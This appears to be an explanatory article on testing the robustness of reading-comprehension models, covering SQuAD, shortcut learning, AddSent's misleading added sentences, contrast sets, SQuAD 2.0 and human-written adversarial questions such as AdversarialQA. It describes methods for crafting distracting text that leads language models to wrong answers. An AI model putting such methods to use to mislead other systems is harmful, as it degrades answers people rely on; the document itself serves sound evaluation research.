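# Adversarial and out-of-distribution testing of reading-comprehension models: what it shows about robustness

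## What is a reading-comprehension model, and what would make it robust?

A reading-comprehension model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and a question about it, and returns an answer. Such programs can help people find a single fact in a long document. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, also use the task to test how well programs understand text, much as schools use it to test pupils. From about 2017, a growing number of them doubted that a high score indicates understanding in a program as it does in a pupil, and began to test how robust the models were.

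Some reading-comprehension datasets offer multiple-choice options, some leave a blank to fill, and some require a free-form answer (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, 2022). Much of the robustness research concerns a fourth format, extractive question answering, in which the model answers by selecting a span (an unbroken run of words) from the passage.

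### The SQuAD task

The dataset at the centre of this research is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues presented in *SQuAD* (2016). They sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and paid online crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph. Workers typed each question, then highlighted the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it. A question that repeats the paragraph's wording gives away where the answer is, so the researchers urged workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting. They collected 107,785 questions. One of them, on a paragraph about rain and snow, is "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?", and the answer is "within a cloud".

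A typical paragraph has about 150 words and therefore more than 11,000 possible spans, so a model that guesses at random will almost never be right. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to the final test, whose answers they kept private. A 2018 revision, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that the paragraph does not answer. "SQuAD" alone normally means the original.

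### Scoring an answer

SQuAD has two measures, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the share of a model's answers that are then identical to a reference answer, meaning one that a crowdworker gave. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer):

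F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) discusses the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", whose reference answer is "John Elway". If a model selects "John Elway of Denver", EM is 0 because the two strings differ. Precision is 2/4 because two of the model's four words are in the reference, and recall is 2/2 because both reference words are in the model's answer. F1 is then 100 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best match. The model's overall F1 is the average over all questions.

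F1 is usually fairer than EM, because people disagree about where an answer starts and stops. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored crowdworkers against one another on the test set, they got an EM of only 77.0 but an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches were like "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". But F1 only counts matching words, so "John Smith" would score 50 on the Elway question for getting the first name right.

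The crowdworkers' 86.8 F1 is also a low baseline for human performance. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues each practised on 500 training questions to learn what SQuAD answers look like, and then averaged 95.1 F1.

### From BiDAF to large language models

Before 2018, researchers typically designed a neural network specifically for this task and trained it on the question-answering dataset. BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow) is the most common example, and one version of it scores 77.2 F1 on the SQuAD test set. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) divides these networks into four layers. An embedding layer turns each word into a list of numbers. An encoding layer adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding words. An interaction layer compares the passage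 and question word by word, and an answer layer predicts where the answer span starts and ends.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, changed the training procedure. Its developers first trained a general-purpose network to fill in missing words across a huge body of text (pretraining), then trained it further on a specific task such as SQuAD (fine-tuning). RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, keeps BERT's basic design but was pretrained for longer on more text. In Miller and colleagues' comparison, a large BERT model reaches 92.7 F1 on SQuAD, and XLNet, another pretrained model, reaches 95.1, level with the practised humans.

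Large language models such as GPT-3 and its successors can do the task without any fine-tuning on SQuAD. The prompt contains the passage, the question and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model writes a reply. EM and F1 are poorly suited to such replies because extra words lower the score. If the reference answer is "John Elway", the reply "The quarterback was John Elway" is correct but gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 67.

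### What a held-out score leaves open

XLNet's score of 95.1 comes from a held-out test, in which the model answers questions that were not in its training set. A model that had only memorised its training answers would do badly on such a test. But the test questions are in-distribution (ID), meaning that they come from the same source and were collected by the same procedure as the training data. SQuAD's training and test questions were all written about Wikipedia articles by the same kind of crowdworker, following the same instructions. Data from another source or procedure are out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether a dataset is ID or OOD depends on what the model was trained on, so SQuAD is ID for a model trained on SQuAD and OOD for one trained on news stories.

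Crowdworkers had the same habits when they wrote the training questions and the test questions, so a model can pass the test by exploiting those habits. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout (an in-distribution test) but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have passed the in-distribution test, and no amount of further in-distribution testing could have distinguished between them.

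Location is a shortcut here, a cue that predicts the answer in a dataset without being part of the task. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD. In the passage, hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, and the question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, so a model that links "when" to dates will answer correctly without using the rest of the question. BiDAF still answered "November 2014" when it was given only the passage and the word "When".

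Over the whole SQuAD development set, BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, 44.6 with only the first four words of each question and 14.9 with only the first word. A second cue is word overlap. For 76% of the questions, the answer lies in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, and BiDAF scored 80.6 on those against 66.4 on the rest. On the 16% of questions where neither cue was enough, it scored 45.2. That score probably overstates BiDAF's reliance on these cues, because the questions were selected partly by BiDAF's own failure when given only the first two words, so they are ones on which it was already weak.

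Weissenborn and colleagues combined the two cues into one rule: choose a phrase of the right type that stands close to words from the question. The rule works for John Elway, whose name is the nearest one to "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" in the paragraph. They built a simple network around this idea, and adding an input that marks whether each passage word also occurs in the question raised its F1 on SQuAD from 58.2 to 71.8. When they inspected 50 of their finished model's correct answers by hand, the rule covered 44 of them, and they traced 35 of 55 errors to it as well. The errors are better evidence that the model relied on the rule, because it could have reached the correct answers in some other way.

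SQuAD is still not a trivial dataset, because a model needs both the passage and the question to do well on it. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) scrambled either the passages or the questions given to QANet, another network of the period. It scored 4.0 F1 with only the questions intact, 14.8 with only the passages intact, and 79.1 with both. By contrast, on one task in bAbI, an artificial dataset, a question-only model reached 91% accuracy, against 93% for the full model. The SQuAD result cannot exclude the possibility that a model relies on the matching rule, since that rule also uses both texts.

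Pretraining did not remove the problem. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of several thousand SQuAD questions. In the hard version of a "who" question, the passage names two people, and the model has to recognise a paraphrase to choose between them. The easy version omits the sentence about the other person, so the model only has to find a name. BiDAF scored 69 F1 on hard test questions after training on hard questions alone, and 55 when nine in ten training questions were easy. BERT scored higher throughout but showed the same decline. Because the training set stayed the same size, adding easy questions also meant removing hard ones, and the decline combines the two effects. In a separate measurement, BERT needed about 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on the easy questions and 350 on the hard ones, which gives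 a little support to the idea that models learn the shortcut first.

### Three things "robust" can mean

Calling a model robust may mean that its answers stay correct after someone deliberately alters the text. If the Elway paragraph gains a sentence about a different quarterback, with a different number, in a different game, the right answer is still John Elway. Jia and Liang's AddSent test adds sentences of this kind. The altered items are adversarial examples, items that someone made or chose because they are likely to make a model fail, but that people still answer correctly. The condition about people excludes items that a model can "fail" without making a mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, cite evidence that a sizeable portion of supposedly harmless alterations to text change the right answer or leave human judges divided.

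Ho and colleagues keep the word "robust" for this sense and call it generalization when a model does well on OOD data, though many other researchers call that robustness too. A model that is robust in this second sense maintains its performance when the passages come from newspapers or product reviews instead of Wikipedia, or when the questions come from people who typed them into a search engine. Such differences, which come from real sources of text or questions and require no tampering, are natural distribution shifts. Wang and colleagues measure both senses the same way, as the share of correct answers that a model trained on data from a distribution D gives on data from a different distribution D′. The two senses differ only in whether D′ was produced deliberately or arose naturally.

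In the remaining sense, a model is robust if it arrives at its answers without relying on shortcuts. Researchers cannot tell this from an overall score, so they have to name a suspected shortcut and compare the model's performance on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it doesn't.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. It might ignore every planted sentence and still do badly on the slang of product reviews. It might also do well on a new dataset only because the shortcut it learned from SQuAD happens to work there too. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) review research on adversarial attacks, new domains and dataset biases, which is close to the same three-way division. They report that a method for improving one sometimes helps with another and sometimes makes it worse. For instance,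 filtering shortcut-prone examples out of the training data has lowered scores on in-distribution data and even on out-of-distribution data. Wang and colleagues note that in image recognition, robustness to artificial alterations may bring little or no robustness to natural shifts. They considered this relationship underexplored for language.

The definition of a shortcut determines whether a model that does well out of distribution can still be using one. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on in-distribution tests and fails on out-of-distribution ones, so by their definition such a model cannot be using one. Ho and colleagues define it as a statistical correlation in the data that permits high performance without all the intended knowledge. Their definition allows for a shortcut that works in many datasets at once.

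The choice matters because each kind of test measures one of these properties directly, but researchers often treat the result as evidence about the others. AddSent measures whether answers survive an added sentence, and people cite it to show that models match words. A test on unfamiliar datasets measures whether performance holds on new sources, and people cite a good result as evidence against shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues examine this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025). A good result is evidence against shortcuts only if the shortcuts that worked in training stop working on the new data.

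## What do misleading sentences added to a passage reveal?

If a model answers by matching words, a sentence that repeats the question's words without answering the question should mislead it. Jia and Liang tested this in 2017 by adding one such sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. To a passage about John Elway, they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A BiDAF model then changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

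### What makes such a test fair

Jia and Liang call a procedure that alters test items an adversary. It takes a passage p, a question q and a reference answer a, and returns an altered item (p′, q′, a′). Some adversaries also use the model under test, f, to choose the alteration. The model's adversarial accuracy is its average score on the altered items:

Adv(f) = (1/N) × Σ F1(f(p′, q′), a′)

Here N is the number of test items, f(p′, q′) is the model's answer, and Σ adds up the scores.

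Jia and Liang require an altered item to be valid, meaning that people must still judge a′ to be the correct answer, and to stay close to the original. They don't define "close" exactly, but their own adversaries only add text to the passage and leave the question and answer unchanged.

The idea came from image recognition, where researchers add noise too faint for people to see and the model changes its label. The correct label stays the same because the noise doesn't change what the picture shows. In a text, however, changing one word can change the meaning. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" look alike but report different events.

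Jia and Liang therefore looked for what they call overstability, in which a model treats two different inputs as equivalent. A reading model makes this mistake when it takes the sentence about Tadakatsu as an answer to a question about Tesla. The opposite mistake is oversensitivity, as when an image model changes its label because of invisible noise. Image models can also be overstable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes small changes to handwritten digits that made people see a different digit. Models that were better at withstanding faint noise agreed with people less often on these images, so reducing oversensitivity can make overstability worse.

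### How AddSent writes a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, has four steps. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
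2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers had assigned one fake answer to each of 26 types, and here it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

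The program then tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If the first step changes no words, or if the crowdworkers discard every version, the item stays as it was. The sentence goes at the end of the passage because putting it first would displace the topic sentence, and putting it in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

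AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks one approved version at random, so it needs no access to the model. AddAny doesn't require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, then keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected F1. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. This search takes many queries and requires the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, not just its final answer.

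### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddOneSent on sixteen published models, using 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. They also gave each question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer.

| Test | Sixteen models, average F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 79.5 |

No model was robust to the added sentences. The highest score under AddSent was 46.6, from a network called Mnemonic Reader. Jia and Liang ran AddAny on only four models, two versions each of BiDAF and a similar network called Match-LSTM. The average score of the four fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

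People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but part of that drop may come from occasional slips rather than the added sentences. AddSent counts the worst result over as many as five versions of an item, and a different group of people answered each version, so one group in five might well have gone wrong even if all five had seen the original passage. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because it has only one version per item. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8.

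Models and people also made different kinds of errors. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models had answered exactly right before the sentence was added and wrong afterward. In 96.6% of these failures, the model's new answer came from the added sentence. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors were unrelated to it. The researchers also read 100 failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for a real answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

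Word overlap helps explain which questions a BiDAF model still answered correctly after a misleading sentence was added. When the model kept its correct answer, the question shared a run of four words with the original passage 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when it failed. The model also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the overlap between the question and the added sentence.

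However, the models gave some matching words more weight than others. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each word of a question contributed to QANet's answer, then examined 1,000 AddSent items that the model had originally answered correctly. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model relied on heavily, the attack failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the other items. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and the model relied on the word "Australia". Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand had no effect, but a version that kept "Australia" and was placed at the start of the passage changed the answer.

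AddAny lowers scores much more than AddSent, but its results are weaker evidence about how models read in general. Word sequences that cut one BiDAF model to 4.8 F1 left a Match-LSTM model at 58.4, so they mostly exploited peculiarities of the model they were made for. AddSent's sentences transferred better to other models. Sentences chosen to defeat the same Match-LSTM model cut BiDAF to 40.3 F1, compared with 34.3 for sentences chosen against BiDAF itself and 45.7 for sentences picked at random.

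### Training on the attack

Jia and Liang tried an obvious remedy, adding misleading sentences to SQuAD's training passages. To save money, they left out the crowdworkers' corrections. BiDAF trained on the altered and original passages together had an F1 of 70.4 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 when trained only on the originals. Its F1 on unaltered passages hardly changed (75.1 compared with 75.8).

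They then made two superficial changes to the test, moving the misleading sentence to the front of the passage and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person's name. The retrained model scored 39.2, little better than the ordinary copy's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers rather than to tell relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. A model that passes an adversarial test may therefore have learned only that test, so researchers need to vary the attack before calling the model robust.

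In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the effects of the two changes, using a stronger successor to BiDAF. After training on AddSent's sentences, the model scored 79.6 on AddSent, 52.0 when the added sentence moved to the front, and 46.9 when the fake answers changed as well, so most of the loss came from position. They then trained the model on sentences placed at random positions, with fake answers drawn from the whole of SQuAD. It scored between 76 and 78 on all four versions of the test and lost about one point on ordinary SQuAD.

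That is a real gain in robustness to changes in the misleading sentence's position and fake answer. But all four versions create that sentence by altering the question in the same way, so the result cannot show that the model would resist other kinds of misleading text. *Power in Numbers* (2024) found a similar limit in ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model. After training with one misleading sentence at the end of each passage, the model scored below 35 F1 on passages with two or more. Training with four or five raised its score above 75 F1 on passages with anywhere from zero to five, as long as they came at the end. It still scored below 40 F1 when a single misleading sentence came at the front.

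It is less clear what a failure on AddSent says about a model that has never seen such sentences. The fault might lie in the model's design, or in SQuAD's training passages, which rarely contain a sentence that resembles the question without answering it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed to find out by training a model briefly on a few items from the difficult test:

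- If its score there recovers and its ordinary score holds, the original training data probably lacked such items.
- If neither score moves, the model itself probably cannot handle them.
- If its ordinary score falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains a cue that the other lacks.

AddSent's sentences produced the last of these outcomes. After training on 400 altered items, BiDAF regained more than 60% of the performance it had lost, but its score on ordinary SQuAD dropped by about 7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that it learned to discount the end of the passage, where many correct answers in ordinary SQuAD lie. Their results therefore don't show whether a network like BiDAF could learn to reject misleading sentences properly. Wang and Bansal's results with more varied training suggest that a stronger network largely could.

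### Pretrained models

Pretraining reduced the drop in scores on the same test. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) measured exact match under AddSent in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. Match-LSTM fell from 60.8 to 24.8, a loss of 59% of its original score, while RoBERTa fell from 85.8 to 61.5, a loss of 28%. RoBERTa scored 77.3 under AddAny, which adds gibberish. That score overstates RoBERTa's robustness, because the search for AddAny's word sequences targeted older models, and the sequences transfer poorly to other models.

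A better score under attack can also come from better ordinary performance. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained a BERT model with small disturbances to its internal word representations. The model did best on AddSent among those compared, but the paper attributes this largely to its high ordinary score. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than the score alone. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-large, a later pretrained model, reached 89.1 F1 on AddOneSent, level with Jia and Liang's crowdworkers. Since no ordinary score can exceed 100, its drop was at most 10.9 points, against an average of 28.8 for the 2017 models, so resistance to these sentences had improved as well as accuracy. Distracting text still works on some newer systems. In *EXCISE* (2026), adding a misleading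 sentence to medical questions lowers the score of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 65% to between 33% and 37%.

### Edits that change the answer

The correct answer never changes in AddSent, so a model could pass by ignoring the added sentence. Another kind of test slightly changes an item's meaning and checks whether the model's answer changes with it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small edits to its test items, usually changing the correct answer. A group of edited versions of one item is called a contrast set. The editors did not see a model's answers while they worked, so that the edits would not simply target one model's weaknesses.

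One of the ten datasets they edited was Quoref, a span-selection dataset whose questions require working out who or what a word such as "he" refers to. In one passage, Matt Helm's job is to "stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. The answer is Helm. Changing the last phrase to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets" makes the answer Tung-Tze. Nearly all the words are the same in both versions, so word overlap gives a model almost no help in choosing between the two men.

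A model built on XLNet scored 70.5 F1 on Quoref's original test and 55.4 on the 700 edited items. Human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4. The edits made the items somewhat harder for everyone, since some added a step of reasoning (asking for a person's father instead of the person) or swapped in rarer names. But the model lost 15.1 points and people lost 6.8, so extra difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the model's loss.

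Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. For Quoref it was 29.9%. This sounds worse than it is because the sets average 2.7 items. A model that got 60% of items right, with its errors scattered at random, would get every item right in only about a quarter of the sets. Consistency is stricter than average F1, and the two are not directly comparable.

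On DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, a model based on BERT fell from 79.9 to 54.2 F1. The edits also targeted known habits of the crowdworkers. For example, when a DROP question asks which of two events came first, the events usually happened in the order the paragraph mentions them. The model scored 47.3 on edits that rearranged events and 67.5 on edits that added reasoning steps, as one would expect if it relied on that order. The evidence is thin, because only about 25 items rearranged events, and Gardner and colleagues did not test people on the DROP edits.

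"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" says that contrast sets, which are made by slightly editing test items, have only "negative predictive power". Failure shows that a model has not learned the distinction between an item and its edited version, but success cannot show that it has learned the task, because editors can write only a few of the possible changes. The paper notes that the same is true of adversarial tests such as Jia and Liang's.

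### Training on questions that have no answer

In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer in the passage, so a model can choose the span that seems most related to the question without checking whether it answers the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 to remove this guarantee. Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that look answerable from the passage but aren't. Unlike the writers of some other datasets, they were not trying to beat a model that answered live. One passage mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A model should decline to answer, but one that matches words may choose the 1940 Act.

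This is close to the distinction a model must make to resist AddSent's sentences, so one might expect training on SQuAD 2.0 to help. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT whose pretraining hides whole spans of text. They trained one copy of each model on the original SQuAD and another on SQuAD 2.0, then added AddOneSent-style sentences to passages whose questions have answers.

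Misleading sentences lowered RoBERTa's F1 from 91.5 to 70.5 when it was trained on the original SQuAD, and by more, from 84.8 to 58.0, when it was trained on SQuAD 2.0. But the SQuAD 2.0 model was less likely to replace a correct answer with a different, wrong one. It did so on 8.0% of questions, compared with 24.5% for the model trained on the original SQuAD. On another 20.5%, the SQuAD 2.0 model switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable", often because it had rejected the false answer without returning to the true one.

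Tran and colleagues then removed the option to decline. The table gives F1 on the passages with misleading sentences.

| Model | Trained on original SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 75.8 |

Scores on unaltered passages were almost the same for both kinds of training, so the gain is in robustness. When the researchers added misleading sentences to five other question-answering datasets, the copies trained on SQuAD 2.0 again scored higher on average (42.3 F1 against 39.3), but they did worse on one of the five.

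Tran and colleagues call this "hidden robustness", but it is of limited practical use because users can make use of it only if they already know that the passage contains an answer. SQuAD 2.0 was created because users often do not know that. The added sentences were also cruder than Jia and Liang's, since no crowdworkers corrected them. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 31 to be meaningless.

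In the same study, Tran and colleagues turned each question into a statement with a fake answer, put "not" before its first adjective, and added it to the passage. The statement keeps almost all the question's words but plainly contradicts it. With the option to decline restored, the SQuAD 2.0 models lost nearly 60 F1 points, and on roughly 40% of questions they went from a correct answer to "unanswerable". Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and judge from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. On this account, training on unanswerable questions taught the models to check the best-matching sentence more carefully, but not to look elsewhere in the passage when it fails the check. The switch to "unanswerable" can be attributed to SQuAD 2.0, because models trained on the original SQuAD never had that option. The researchers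 did not run this attack on those models, so it is unclear how much of the total loss is due to SQuAD 2.0.

Training a model differently on the same data can remove much of its vulnerability to attack. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) reports a training method that reduced the drop in F1 under adversarial attack from 40.7 points to 13.2 for SQuAD 2.0 models.

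## Do questions written to defeat a model make better tests and better models?

A program builds all of AddSent's misleading sentences in the same way, so a model can learn to recognise them. People can vary their tricks and adjust them when they see how a model responds. In adversarial data collection, people try to write questions that a model answering live will get wrong. Researchers use these questions to test models. They also train models on them, hoping that a model will stop relying on its shortcuts after seeing many questions on which those shortcuts fail.

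### How people beat three models

DROP and Quoref already had workers write questions against a live model, but only to test particular skills, such as arithmetic or working out what a pronoun refers to. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) let workers ask any question that a span of the passage answers. The resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, has 36,000 questions about SQuAD passages, a third written against BiDAF, a third against a large BERT and a third against a large RoBERTa. All three models had trained on SQuAD, where they scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 respectively.

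A worker typed a question and highlighted the answer in the passage, and the model then gave its own answer. If the two answers had an F1 above 40, the model won and the worker tried again. The threshold was low enough to allow harmless differences, such as "New York City" against "New York", which has an F1 of 80. Only questions that beat the model entered the dataset. Workers earned two dollars for up to five of them, and succeeded on 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

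A question may also beat a model because it is unclear, or because its writer highlighted the wrong answer. Bartolo and colleagues therefore had three other people answer every validation and test question, and removed a question if none of the three matched the writer's answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed this check, compared with 83% of those written against RoBERTa.

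The new questions were much less literal than SQuAD's. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer in nearly the question's own words for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Workers saw on-screen advice to avoid the passage's wording, but SQuAD's workers had received similar advice, so the live feedback probably explains much of the difference.

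The table gives F1 scores on the test questions. Each model score is an average over ten copies trained on SQuAD alone.

| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 70.1 | 86.9 | 86.3 | not measured |
| Written against BiDAF | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Written against BERT | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 76.9 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 | 73.7 |

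The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because Bartolo and colleagues kept only one reference answer per question. The human scores are approximate because the single reference also lowered them, while removing questions whose answers nobody else could match raised them. Neither effect is likely to explain the 47-point gap between people and RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa, so most of these questions expose real failures.

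### Is the test fair to the model it was built to beat?

Whether BERT or RoBERTa scores higher depends on which one the workers were trying to beat. RoBERTa leads by 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT, and BERT leads by 2.2 points on those written against RoBERTa.

Selection alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and have no mistakes in common. On a test made of the first model's ten mistakes, the first model scores 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally good. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that a new model can rank first on such a test by making fewer mistakes than the targeted model, or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose the new model's own mistakes.

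Critics also object that skills the targeted model has mastered tend to disappear from the test, even if the task requires them. This happened to some extent in AdversarialQA, which has fewer "when" questions than SQuAD and fewer answers that are dates, names or numbers, which models trained on SQuAD usually handle well.

Some of a model's failures are accidents of a single training run. The copy of RoBERTa that workers wrote questions against scores 0 EM on them by construction, and 5.9 F1. When Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, the copies averaged 16.1 EM and 26.7 F1. The table above therefore reports scores for new copies. All copies of RoBERTa still share some weaknesses, though, and these lower the targeted model's scores.

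To measure this bias properly, researchers would need to build the same test against many models, and paying people to write it each time is expensive. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, instead took existing test sets and used an algorithm called AFLite to remove the items that were easy for a given model, the adversary. AFLite represents each item by the numbers that the adversary computes for it. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, discards the items that enough of them get right, and repeats this on the rest.

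Phang and colleagues used 18 adversaries to filter four datasets. Two tested common sense with multiple-choice questions. The other two, MNLI and SNLI, tested natural language inference, which is deciding whether one statement follows from another. The items left by stronger adversaries were harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% on the items left by the strongest adversary.

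The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next. That could be noise, since all the scores on the hardest inference sets lay between about 35% and 45%, where a few items can move a model several places. But nearly every model lost several places, and none gained any, when tested on items filtered using its own pretrained version. Noise explains this poorly, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up.

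Filtering with stronger adversaries also left more items on which the original human labellers had disagreed. Some of those items may be hard, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. AdversarialQA shows a similar trend. As the targeted model got stronger, a smaller share of questions passed the human check, and human scores fell.

There is less evidence about questions that people write. Phang and colleagues examined AdversarialQA and the dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which workers wrote inference items in three rounds. RoBERTa, the target in the last two rounds, scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored at about chance. Difficulty alone would normally lower a model's score only to chance, so the further drop suggests that it came from selecting items that RoBERTa got wrong. On AdversarialQA, the targeted models did only slightly worse than others of similar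 strength, and stronger models still tended to score higher. Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion because they had only two targeted models to examine, BERT and RoBERTa.

AdversarialQA is therefore better at showing that models fail than at ranking them, especially when one of the models is the target or a close relative. Its three sets help with ranking, because a model that leads on all three is unlikely to lead only because its mistakes are unusual. Bartolo and colleagues suggest writing questions against several models at once, so that the test depends less on the quirks of any one of them. Bowman and Dahl would prefer ordinary tests for routine use, with occasional competitions in which people write questions aimed at each of several systems and researchers compare how hard each one is to beat.

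### How long do such tests stay hard?

A test built against one model can become easy for later ones, leaving little gap between their scores and people's. After training on SQuAD and all of AdversarialQA's training questions, RoBERTa scored 74.1 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF, while humans scored 78.5.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a way to detect when this has happened. Their measure, AdvScore, rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability of a correct answer is

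p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled test-takers from unskilled ones. If skill equals difficulty, p is one half. An ambiguous question has a γ near zero, because skill hardly helps anyone answer it.

The score of a question starts from the margin μ, which is the value of p for above-average people minus its value for above-average models:

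AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people, so a contentious question counts for less. κ runs from 0 to 1 and rewards questions that separate test-takers well. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. A negative score means the models find the questions easier than people do.

Sung and colleagues computed the score for four adversarial datasets, using human answers and ten models released up to 2024. None of the datasets supplies a passage, so the results apply to AdversarialQA only by analogy. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote against a live model, scored highest of the four in 2020 but dropped to 0.13 by 2024. Scores have been negative since 2022 for FM2, which consists of claims to check, and Bamboogle, whose questions combine two facts.

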